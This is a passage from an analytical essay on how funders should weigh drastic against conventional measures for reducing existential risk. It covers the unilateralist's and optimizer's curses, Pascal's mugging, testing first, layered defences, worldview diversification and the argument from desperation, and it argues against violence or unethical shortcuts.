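Bostrom and colleagues recommend discussing the evidence with the other people who could act. If that isn't possible, each person should consider how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it, and set a higher standard for acting. In a simple version of their model, the true values of proposals average zero, and the errors in estimating them vary as much as the values themselves. Each person should then act only if the estimated value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, or one standard deviation when four could.

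The $1 billion measure had an expected net gain of five basis points. If the standard deviation were 10 basis points, a funder who was one of two able to pay for it should require an expected net gain of at least 5.4 basis points, and one of four should require 10. So even before considering the price, a funder in either position should not pay for the measure unless the others also think it is worthwhile.

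The same problem arises when anyone can block a good proposal. If a treaty needed the agreement of 190 countries, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 85%. The curse is therefore not a reason to require unanimity. A group that could act by majority would be less vulnerable to a single reckless or stubborn member.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points to the paper's concession that history doesn't support its principle. Plenty of progress has come from people who ignored the majority. That is a good argument against conformity in science or art, where society can usually recover from a mistake. It is much less reassuring about actions that might cause an existential catastrophe, because the historical record can't include failures that left no one to record them.

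### Losing other people's cooperation

A drastic measure can also do harm by making conventional work less effective. Arms inspectors need governments to let them in, and biosecurity depends on laboratory staff reporting accidents. Suppose conventional work would remove 100 basis points of risk over the next decade. If attempting the $1 billion measure caused enough distrust to make that work 5% less effective, the work would remove five fewer basis points, which would cancel the measure's entire net gain. The distrust could arise even if the measure never went ahead.

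Hiding the reason for a ban can spread the knowledge the ban is meant to suppress. In Bostrom's alternative history, the American government tries to ban nuclear physics without explaining why. Physicists who have lost their jobs speculate about the reason, and some of them work it out. A few then tell their colleagues or publish it to protest against the ban.

These losses are hard to estimate, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero. They are partly avoidable. Governments that negotiated a measure openly might gain trust even if it failed, while a secret attempt to force it on others could damage unrelated treaties.

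### Rights as costs and as limits

One way to allow for people's rights is to count a violation as another bad consequence. This fits the view, described in *Doing Wrong with Others* (Kevin Baum, 2025), that an action is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. On that view, imprisoning 800,000 innocent people is very bad, but it would be right if every alternative were worse.

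If violations of rights are simply weighed against future lives, they count for almost nothing when the future is very long. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by one basis point would save 10¹² lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. That reduction would seem to justify almost anything done to people now, including killing most of them. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the calculation.

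The alternative is to treat rights as limits on what anyone may do. The funder then removes the forbidden options before comparing the rest. Suppose a forbidden measure would remove 12 basis points of risk and the best permitted one 10. Someone who believes in the limit accepts the extra two basis points of risk. On intermediate views, a government may override some rights to avert a disaster, but only if the disaster is close and nothing milder would work. A 10% chance that someone will invent a black ball in the next 30 years falls far short of that standard.

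Legitimacy has practical value, because people are more likely to obey rules they had a say in, and a funder can count that as a benefit. But if people have a right to a say in how they are governed, a world government imposed by one superpower would wrong them even if it reduced existential risk. Bostrom notes that his argument doesn't require fully legitimate means, which is a good reason not to treat it as a complete case for any policy.

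### Why a favourable calculation doesn't justify violence

If rights are limits on what people may do, nobody may kill or injure those who work on a dangerous technology, even if doing so seemed likely to lower existential risk for everyone else. Such violence would be wrong even if only consequences counted.

The victims would certainly suffer, while the benefit would depend on a long series of guesses. Other people could continue the work, perhaps in secret and with less attention to safety. Governments and the public would probably turn against everyone who had warned of the danger, including those doing research or negotiating treaties. As with the $1 billion measure, small changes in the estimated chance of backfire would reverse the result.

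The unilateralist's curse applies especially strongly to decisions about violence. If 1,000 people considered the question and each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding in favour of violence, at least one would almost certainly do so. Anyone who favours violence when nearly everyone with the same concerns rejects it should assume they are mistaken.

States use force to uphold laws, including laws on dangerous materials, but an estimate of risk is not enough to make that force legitimate. States also need public rules, evidence against the particular person, and courts that can overrule the police. A private person acting on their own estimate of risk has none of these, but can still campaign for laws on dangerous materials or pay for research.

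## Long shots and unreliable estimates

A funder who compares many proposals will usually favour the one with the highest estimated benefit per dollar. That estimate is probably too high, even if the people who made it were careful and unbiased, because a proposal can rank first by being good or by being overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a way to correct for it.

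In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of one (a measure of the errors' typical size). The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option expects that much on average and gets nothing. The disappointment is smaller if the options really differ, because the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate, but it shrinks quite slowly. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper had put it at 0.22. The problem gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations on average.

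If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the funder's best bet. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in expecting too much from the choice.

Untested options are a bigger problem because their estimates are less reliable. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them well studied and half speculative. Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate in 93% of the simulations, and choosing the project with the highest estimate was a mistake about 70% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the highest estimate.

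However, conventional work on existential risk is less well studied than the reliable projects in that simulation. One comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* uses AI safety research as its example of an uncertain option and compares it with giving cash to poor people. A refuge and AI safety research may be closer to each other in reliability than either is to a malaria charity.

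### Correcting a hundredfold advantage

The correction combines the estimate with a prior, which is a judgment of how good such options usually are, made before seeing the estimate. The corrected value is a weighted average:

*α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior, where *α* = 1/(1 + (*e*/*s*)²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the errors and *s* is the standard deviation of the options' true values. In titotal's simulation, *α* was 0.8 for the well-studied projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a well-studied one. With this correction, the donor chose correctly about 75% of the time.

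Estimates of existential risk reduction usually come from multiplying several uncertain numbers, so the errors multiply too. A logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten (an order of magnitude), therefore suits them better. Suppose a funder's prior is that a new drastic measure is about as cost-effective as conventional work, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The funder would then expect about two-thirds of such measures to be between a third and three times as cost-effective as conventional work.

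An analyst estimates that one measure is 100 times as good as conventional work, or two orders of magnitude better. If the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of one order, *α* is 1/(1 + (1/0.5)²), or 0.2. The corrected value is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, which makes the measure about 2.5 times as good. The measure still has a 19% chance of being worse than conventional work. If the standard deviation is only half an order, *α* is 0.5, the measure is ten times as good, and the chance that it is worse falls to about 0.2%.

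If conventional work costs $100 million per basis point, the measure would seem to cost $1 million. After the correction, it would cost $40 million with the less reliable estimate and $10 million with the more reliable one.

These ratios are medians. Expected value depends on the averages, which are higher, at about 4.3 for the less reliable estimate. But the prior's average was also above 1, at 1.9. If the funder had set that average to 1, so that new measures were as good as conventional work on average, the corrected average would be 2.5.

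Assuming an error of one order of magnitude may be too optimistic. The two estimates for resilient foods described earlier, from ALLFED and Marie Buhl, differed by a factor of about 100. If that gap is typical of independent estimates, each has an error of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold advantage shrinks to about 1.7-fold. However, some errors affect both sides of a comparison. An analyst who overestimates the risk of a pandemic will overrate both refuges and vaccines, and the error partly cancels when the funder divides one estimate by the other.

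### Does the prior decide the result?

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He thought a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews averaging five. A beer-ranking website adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten extra imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88.

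The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Nobody even knows the average for charities. He concluded that funders usually can't make the correction with an explicit formula, and should rely partly on intuition and prefer options with strong evidence.

Critics object that the prior then determines the result. The table shows the corrected estimate for a measure originally estimated to be 100 times as good as conventional work, using a prior centred on the two being equally good.

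| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of half an order | Error of one order | Error of two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Half an order | 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| One order | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |

David Barry, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the spread in cost-effectiveness matters for health charities. He supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5%. If cost-effectiveness varied by four orders of magnitude across the middle 95% of charities, a typical one would save a life for about $4,500, compared with about $260 if it varied by only one order of magnitude.

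The shape of the prior also matters. In the example with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, a measure has only about one chance in 32,000 of being at least 100 times as good as conventional work, so the funder has almost ruled out that possibility in advance. Suppose instead that 1% of drastic measures are 100 times as good as conventional work and the rest are only equal to it. If the better measures are ten times as likely as the rest to receive a favourable estimate, such an estimate raises the chance that a measure is one of them from 1% to about 9%. The measure is then worth about ten times as much as conventional work on average, although it is probably no better.

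A funder can't avoid the objection by leaving out the prior, because taking an estimate of 100 at face value means assuming that every ratio was equally plausible beforehand. The correction is more useful for showing how good the evidence must be than for producing a precise answer. In a reply to *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky himself agreed with the title. He thought the possibility of an enormous benefit neither ruled out a donation nor showed that it was a good one.

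Funders also need to avoid making the same correction twice. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies the benefit that studies found for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on one experiment. Applying the full formula to the reduced figure would discount deworming again for the same weakness.

### Pascal's mugging

A different problem arises when the probability of success is tiny but the amount at stake is enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

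Karnofsky's correction is one way to avoid this problem. Suppose that the values of ordinary actions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that a claim to produce a value of *X* has an error with a standard deviation of *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more.

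Karnofsky's argument works only if extreme values have an extremely low prior probability. Toby Ord replied to him that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for Pascal's mugging. If doubling the promised payoff cuts its probability by less than half, the larger promise still has a higher expected value.

Some philosophers think we should accept the argument. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some benefit, even a finite one, is large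 enough to make the gamble better.

Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd to him too, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being wrong as when it had a one in a million chance. His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. For example, someone might avoid fanaticism by holding that each additional happy life adds less value as the total grows. The value of a gamble on the future would then depend on how many people had lived happily in ancient Egypt, even though the gamble can't affect them.

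### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the problem is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

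Any theory about such choices must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

- A **reckless** theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A **timid** theory sometimes permits refusing an unlimited increase in the reward to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- A **non-transitive** theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

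Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, while a timid person's choices may depend on remote events that nobody can influence. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't help much, because if people handle that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving recklessness any credence makes them reckless.

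Schwitzgebel (2024) responds, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, that people can stop using formal decision theory when enormous values make it break down. This is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't tell a funder when to stop. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, accepts that refusing such gambles is intuitively very appealing, but argues that nobody can consistently maintain that intuition in every case.

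### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Wilkinson attributes it to the eighteenth-century scholars d'Alembert and Buffon and, more recently, to the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton. Any threshold will seem arbitrary. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would value the devil's 13,808th ticket but treat the 13,809th as worthless, even though it offers ten times the reward with almost the same probability.

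The proposal is also a problem for ordinary donors. If research costs $100 million per basis point, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers existential risk by one in 100 million. The same gift towards the refuge in the earlier example, at $400 million per basis point, lowers it by one in 400 million. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would give to neither.

If the threshold applies to what all the donors achieve together, both projects are well above it. The research has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe for each $100 million donated, and the $2 billion refuge has a one in 2,000 chance. Tiny probabilities therefore give no special reason to reject drastic measures. The essay *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) defends work on AI risk in a similar way. It agrees with a critic that arguments from tiny probabilities are very shaky, but denies that the case for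 the work depends on such arguments.

The objection does apply to a measure whose supporters rely on an enormous benefit to make up for a tiny chance of success. When choosing between two ways of reducing existential risk, that benefit matters only if one would protect humanity for longer than the other. Otherwise, the value of the future cancels out of the comparison.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, spending $100 million on research to remove one basis point of this century's risk would add 0.0005 centuries to humanity's expected future. A space settlement with a one in a trillion chance of giving humanity another billion centuries would add twice as much. But research might also secure such a future, for example by finding a permanent way to make AI safe. If its chance of doing so were two in a trillion, the ranking would reverse. Nobody can tell those chances apart, so they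 are a poor basis for choosing between research and a settlement, and a funder should compare effects it can estimate.

### Twelve hypothetical projects

Even at a chance of one in ten, some donors would prefer a more reliable project. In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy examined how such preferences affect the case for reducing existential risk. She invented twelve projects, each costing $100 million, that differed in the chance of having any effect, the chance that an effect would be good, the size of a possible backfire, and the reduction in risk if the project succeeded. She compared them with malaria nets and campaigns for farmed animals, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years.

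If donors care only about expected value, malaria nets beat just one of the twelve projects. Duffy then applied formulas for different kinds of risk aversion. Two of them represent donors who dislike the possibility that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Seven of the projects had a 45% chance of backfiring if they had any effect, and even a slight aversion of this kind made all seven worse than doing nothing. Malaria nets beat ten of the twelve projects under one of these two formulas and seven under the other.

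Comparing two of the projects is a useful test of long shots. One has an 81% chance of reducing risk, and the other has an 11% chance but reduces it about ten times as much if it works. Each has a 9% chance of raising the risk, although the long shot can raise it much more. On average they remove almost the same amount of risk, at roughly $140 million per basis point. The table gives their value in years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for each attitude to risk. The figures below the first row are approximate because Duffy published them as rounded logarithms.

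| What the donor wants | Reliable project | Long shot | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest expected value | 844 | 806 | 19 |
| To avoid achieving nothing or doing harm, first formula | −16 | −500 | 20 |
| To avoid achieving nothing or doing harm, second formula | 100 | −500 | 16 |
| To avoid uncertain effects on the risk, mild aversion | 790 | 200 | 20 |
| To avoid uncertain effects on the risk, stronger aversion | 630 | −400 | 16 |
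| To avoid the worst outcomes for the world | 130 | 130 | 20 |
| To avoid both the worst outcomes and uncertain effects | 100 | −60 | 16 |

The first two formulas for risk aversion represent much the same attitude, yet even the reliable project is worth funding under only one of them. The inputs are also guesses. Duffy assumed that every project does good on average and that the harm from a backfire never exceeds the benefit of success. Both assumptions favor drastic measures.

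She designed the study to compare existential risk with other causes, but it also shows which attitudes would matter when choosing between two ways of reducing the same risk. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes value the reliable project and the long shot equally, because both leave humanity with almost the same overall chance of extinction. Those who dislike achieving nothing, doing harm or being unsure of their effect prefer the reliable project.

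Wanting to avoid achieving nothing is a weak reason to choose conventional work, since it concerns the donor's own record. The people whose lives are at stake have no reason to care whose money saved them. Uncertainty about a measure's effects is a better reason for caution, especially if further study could reduce it.

Duffy also stipulated what each project would achieve, whereas a real funder has only estimates. If the two projects looked equally good and the funder thought both were typical of their kind, correcting for error would change little. But if the long shot looked ten times as good and its estimate had an error of one order of magnitude, applying the prior used above would reduce its advantage to a factor of about 1.6.

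## Hedging, testing first and the argument from desperation

A funder who can't tell whether a long shot would work can pay for a study first, build the project in stages, or spread the money over several measures, instead of paying for all of it or ignoring it.

### Paying to find out first

Suppose a $1 billion project has a 10% chance of removing 10 basis points of existential risk and otherwise removes none. Conventional work would remove one basis point per $200 million, or five for the same money. Funding the project without testing it first removes one basis point on average, four fewer than conventional work would.

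Suppose that a $20 million study would settle whether the project works. In the 10% of cases where it does, the funder builds it and removes 10 basis points. In the other 90%, the funder pays for conventional work and removes five. The average is 5.5, half a basis point more than conventional work alone. The $20 million would have bought 0.1 basis points of conventional work, so the net gain is 0.4, and the funder should be willing to pay up to $100 million for the study. If the project had only a 2% chance of working, the study would add 0.1 basis points, just enough to cover its cost.

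Real studies make mistakes, and these can make testing first a waste of money. Suppose the study approves 80% of projects that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. An approved project then has a 31% chance of working and removes 3.1 basis points of risk on average. Conventional work removes five, so the funder would choose it whatever the study found, and the $20 million would be wasted. If the study approved only 5% of the bad projects, an approved project would have a 64% chance of working. The study would then add about 0.18 basis points of risk reduction on average, or 0.08 after subtracting its cost.

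Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the same idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), events that could badly damage or destroy civilisation. Using deliberately simple inputs, the paper compared tracking and deflecting asteroids for 30 years, at $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone in the world, at $1.8 trillion. If the food helped only after an asteroid or comet impact, tracking and deflection had a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective. If it also helped after a nuclear war, storing food had an 80% chance of being the better choice. Perfect information about the risks and the two measures would be worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

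Those values are upper limits, since no study removes all uncertainty. The $400 million figure is also questionable, because Barrett's formula can give research some value even when nobody expects it to change the choice. By the definition used in the $20 million example, research that changed the choice one time in a thousand would be worth very little. But the example still shows the danger of studying one risk at a time, since including nuclear war reversed the ranking. Barrett suggests making rough estimates for many risks first, then adding detail where information would be worth most.

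### What a trial can reveal

Building the first part of a project can sometimes replace a study. Suppose the first stage of the $1 billion project would show whether the rest will work. If that stage costs $50 million, starting the project gains about 0.28 basis points on average. If the stage costs $200 million, starting it loses 0.4 basis points, because the funder spends too much before finding out. The break-even cost is about $110 million.

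Resilient foods suit this approach well, because a pilot plant costs a small fraction of the whole programme and hardly anyone suffers if it fails. Designers of sealed shelters can also begin cheaply, by testing filters and then asking volunteers to live inside for a month. These tests would show whether the occupants could survive, but not whether people outside would rebuild civilisation without the occupants' help. A space settlement is harder to test, because a small base wouldn't show whether children could grow up healthy there or whether the settlers could manage without supplies from Earth. Most of the money would be spent before anyone knew.

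Governments could try out parts of a halt to AI development, for example by letting inspectors into a few computing centres or stopping large training runs for a month. That would test the inspections, but it would show much less about whether countries would respect a ten-year halt while they suspected a rival of cheating.

A small trial of universal surveillance could be misleading. Cameras in one city might catch a lot of criminals, but the main danger is that a government would use the system to stay in power. A trial in a city still overseen by national courts and newspapers is unlikely to reveal that danger. Once it became apparent in a national system, the people who wanted to switch the system off might no longer be able to. Nobody can test a pivotal act in stages either, because it is supposed to change the world in a single step.

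### Three layers of defence

A funder can also hedge by paying for measures that work at different points in a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Against an engineered virus, these might be laboratory security, rapid vaccination and a refuge. The probability of extinction from a given danger is:

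*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. If these are 20%, 30% and 5%, the risk is 0.3%, or 30 basis points.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one the funder can halve the most times, instead of comparing cuts in percentage points. A probability close to 100% is usually a bad target. For example, after a large asteroid hits the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

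A fallback is worth more when prevention is likely to fail. Suppose a $2 billion refuge lowers *e* from 5% to 4%. With the numbers above, where prevention has a 20% chance of failing, the refuge removes six basis points of risk at about $333 million each. If that chance were 80%, it would remove 24 basis points at about $83 million each.

But a high chance of failure makes prevention more valuable too, because cutting an 80% chance by a fifth would also remove 24 basis points. The refuge gains an advantage over prevention only if the high chance of failure means that prevention has become harder to improve. And if *e* is near 100%, as it may be for a hostile AI, a refuge does little good, however likely prevention is to fail.

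They argue that a funder with a large enough budget should usually spend a substantial amount on all three layers, because returns fall as spending on each one grows. A small budget may run out before returns on the best layer fall below those on the others. They don't work out how to divide money between different dangers, and their formula leaves out how one layer affects another. For instance, travel restrictions might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment.

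The layers can also fail together. The deadliest accident in aviation was a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a regional war that didn't threaten the survival of anyone outside the region could damage the cooperation that all three layers need. A funder might therefore do more good by preventing such a war than by strengthening any one layer.

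### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a broader hedge. The foundation divides its resources among four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One emphasises measurable improvements in people's lives now, another the prevention of global catastrophes, a third scientific progress, and the fourth animal suffering.

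Coefficient Giving spreads its money across worldviews mainly because there may be no common scale for comparing them. It also expects the best opportunities under each worldview to run out, and wants to be able to change course if its views change. Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, an earlier account of the policy, guessed that giving ten times as much to one of the foundation's causes might do only about twice as much good. Suppose he is right, and there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best achieves only 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the money would do more good only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others.

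He also imagines people with different values agreeing on a rule before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up far richer than the rest should support the others' causes too, until returns fell sharply. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, but everyone else would gain a great deal.

Only part of this applies to a choice between drastic and conventional measures. People who disagree about whether a halt would work disagree about facts, and can compare their predictions in basis points. If the dispute is about whether to count future people, they have no common scale, which is a better reason to divide the money. Diminishing returns matter in both cases.

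Sempere (2023), who also proposed the funding bars described earlier, objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* to letting the different sides negotiate. He thinks the resulting values would depend on arbitrary things, such as which negotiator was more stubborn, and that a funder might do better by deciding how much it values different outcomes and trying to maximise the total. Suppose a foundation has separate budgets for conventional and drastic measures. For lack of money, it rejects conventional projects that would reduce existential risk at $150 million per basis point, while it funds drastic ones at $400 million. Moving $300 million to the conventional budget would gain two basis points and lose 0.75, so a foundation that cared only about existential risk would not keep the budgets separate.

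Small donors have less reason to divide their money. If a stranger gave $1,000 to AI safety research yesterday, a donor deciding where to give $1,000 today wouldn't conclude that the field had received enough. She has no more reason to conclude this if yesterday's donation was her own. Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that the most persuasive reasons to diversify apply to large grantmakers. He thinks people should maximise expected welfare when choosing on others' behalf, even if they would be more cautious for themselves.

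Philosophers disagree about whether donors should split their money between causes. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* defends splitting on the grounds that people may reasonably want to avoid risk, or dislike options whose chances they don't know. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that the right split also depends on the decision rule. A funder who goes by their best guess about each cause gives everything to one, while a funder who guards against the worst case gives each an equal share. For existential risk, Snowden's case against splitting seems stronger, because other people already fund both AI safety and resilient foods, and splitting $1,000 between them hardly changes how well protected the world is.

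### When everything else seems to have failed

Hedging makes sense when several measures have a reasonable chance of helping. Some people think that conventional work no longer does, and conclude that a drastic measure is the only choice left. Their argument runs:

1. Catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course.
2. Conventional work will not prevent it.
3. Extreme measures are therefore justified.

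The conclusion of the argument from desperation doesn't follow, because neither premise is about the extreme measures. A patient whom no known treatment can save still has no reason to drink bleach. The argument needs another premise, that the extreme measure would lower the risk more than any other use of the same resources. The measure must also stay within whatever moral limits apply.

If the risk is 99%, a measure that backfires can destroy only the remaining 1% chance of survival, so supporters might reply that there is nothing to lose. But when success is that unlikely, measures that help usually achieve less too.

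To see why, consider the odds of catastrophe, which are its probability divided by the probability of avoiding it. A 50% risk means odds of 1, and a 99% risk means odds of 99. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is useful because it stretches out probabilities near zero and one, as Howes (2021) explains in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*. If work on a danger lowers the log-odds by a small amount δ, the risk *p* falls by approximately:

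δ × *p*(1 − *p*)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50% risk and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same push changes the probability of catastrophe about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%.

Work would affect the odds in this way if researchers had to reach some unknown standard in time. A little more progress may be enough if the standard is probably only slightly above what they will achieve, but it will almost certainly leave them short if the standard is probably far above that. This is only a model, and a real breakthrough might not follow it. But someone who thinks the risk is 99% despite all the work so far can hardly expect a modest amount of extra work to halve it.

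As catastrophe becomes more likely, a drastic measure loses value at the same rate as research on the same problem. Suppose that $2.5 billion spent on research would cut the odds of an AI catastrophe by 1%, and that an emergency project to solve the same technical problem would cut them by 2% for the same money. At 50% risk, the research costs about $100 million per basis point of risk reduction and the emergency project $50 million. At 99% risk, they cost about $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion. The project is twice as cost-effective in both cases, so greater pessimism does not strengthen the case for choosing it over the research.

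Only an independent route, one that could succeed even if the original problem remained unsolved, avoids this. Suppose such a route has a 1% chance of saving humanity whenever everything else fails. It then removes 1% of the risk, so it becomes more valuable as the risk rises. The table gives approximate risk reductions in basis points.

| Risk | Research that cuts the odds by 1% | Emergency project that cuts the odds by 2% | Independent route with a 1% chance |
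|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 |

At 50% risk, if the independent route costs $5 billion, it is no better than research, since both cost $100 million per basis point. At 99% risk, it costs about $50 million per basis point and is about 50 times as cost-effective as research, which gives the pessimist a real argument for a drastic measure.

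Two things weaken the argument. The first is doubt about the pessimism. A funder who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 99% should expect the research to remove about 13 basis points of risk, nearly all of them from the 50% case. The research then costs about $190 million per basis point, compared with $67 million for the independent route, so the independent route's advantage shrinks from fiftyfold to less than threefold.

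The other is that few routes are independent of each other. A halt to AI development doesn't require anyone to know how to make AI safe, but it requires governments to take the danger seriously and trust each other. Conventional work may be failing because that seriousness and trust are missing. Suppose the risk is 99% and a halt has a 1% chance of happening. If governments would agree to a halt only in the 1% of futures where they would have handled AI well anyway, it doesn't reduce the risk. Supporters of a halt need to show that it could happen in futures where everything else fails.

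### Yudkowsky's warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent years on the technical problem of making AI safe. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarises Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a plausible plan for making advanced AI safe, and that the right response is to increase the log-odds of survival as much as possible by trying to "die with dignity". Ladish finds that slogan depressing and doubts it would help people do their best work, but doesn't dispute the goal.

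Yudkowsky's essay is one of the clearest warnings against the argument from desperation, although it appeared on April Fools' Day and he teased readers about whether he meant it. He accepts both premises, but he thinks people who feel doomed are liable to adopt a scheme because it is their last hope, and to dismiss every objection by saying that everyone will die otherwise. He thinks such schemes are usually harmful, and that they take resources from work that might let people exploit unexpected good luck.

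He applies this to the reply that people should act as if their scheme will work, because their actions matter only if it does. He says people could justify at most one such assumption, but in practice they make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact, until they are planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one. For example, if three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, a plan that relies on one of them has a 10% chance of working at best, and a plan that relies on all three has at most a 0.1% chance.

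Yudkowsky also thinks that despair doesn't justify lying or abandoning other ethical restraints. He doesn't believe that any extreme and unethical act would save the world, so the person who commits one would give up their principles for nothing. This is a prediction rather than an absolute limit. Someone more confident in their own plan might think it didn't apply to them, but the unilateralist's curse is a good reason for them to reconsider.

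Pessimists can respond to the failure of conventional work in more ordinary ways. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that the institute expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that safety research was very unlikely to keep up with progress in AI, so people would have to slow AI down if they couldn't speed up the research.

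That is a much better argument than the one from desperation, because it gives a reason to expect the alternative to help. If another dollar of research achieves almost nothing, campaigning for a slowdown has a low opportunity cost, even if it is unlikely to succeed. But the argument needs evidence about what the next dollar would achieve, because research that has not yet solved the problem may still be a good use of money. The same reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work, which may need different skills. Campaigners would also need officials and the public to believe them. Yudkowsky objects to lying partly because it would destroy this trust, which is the main thing a halt depends on.
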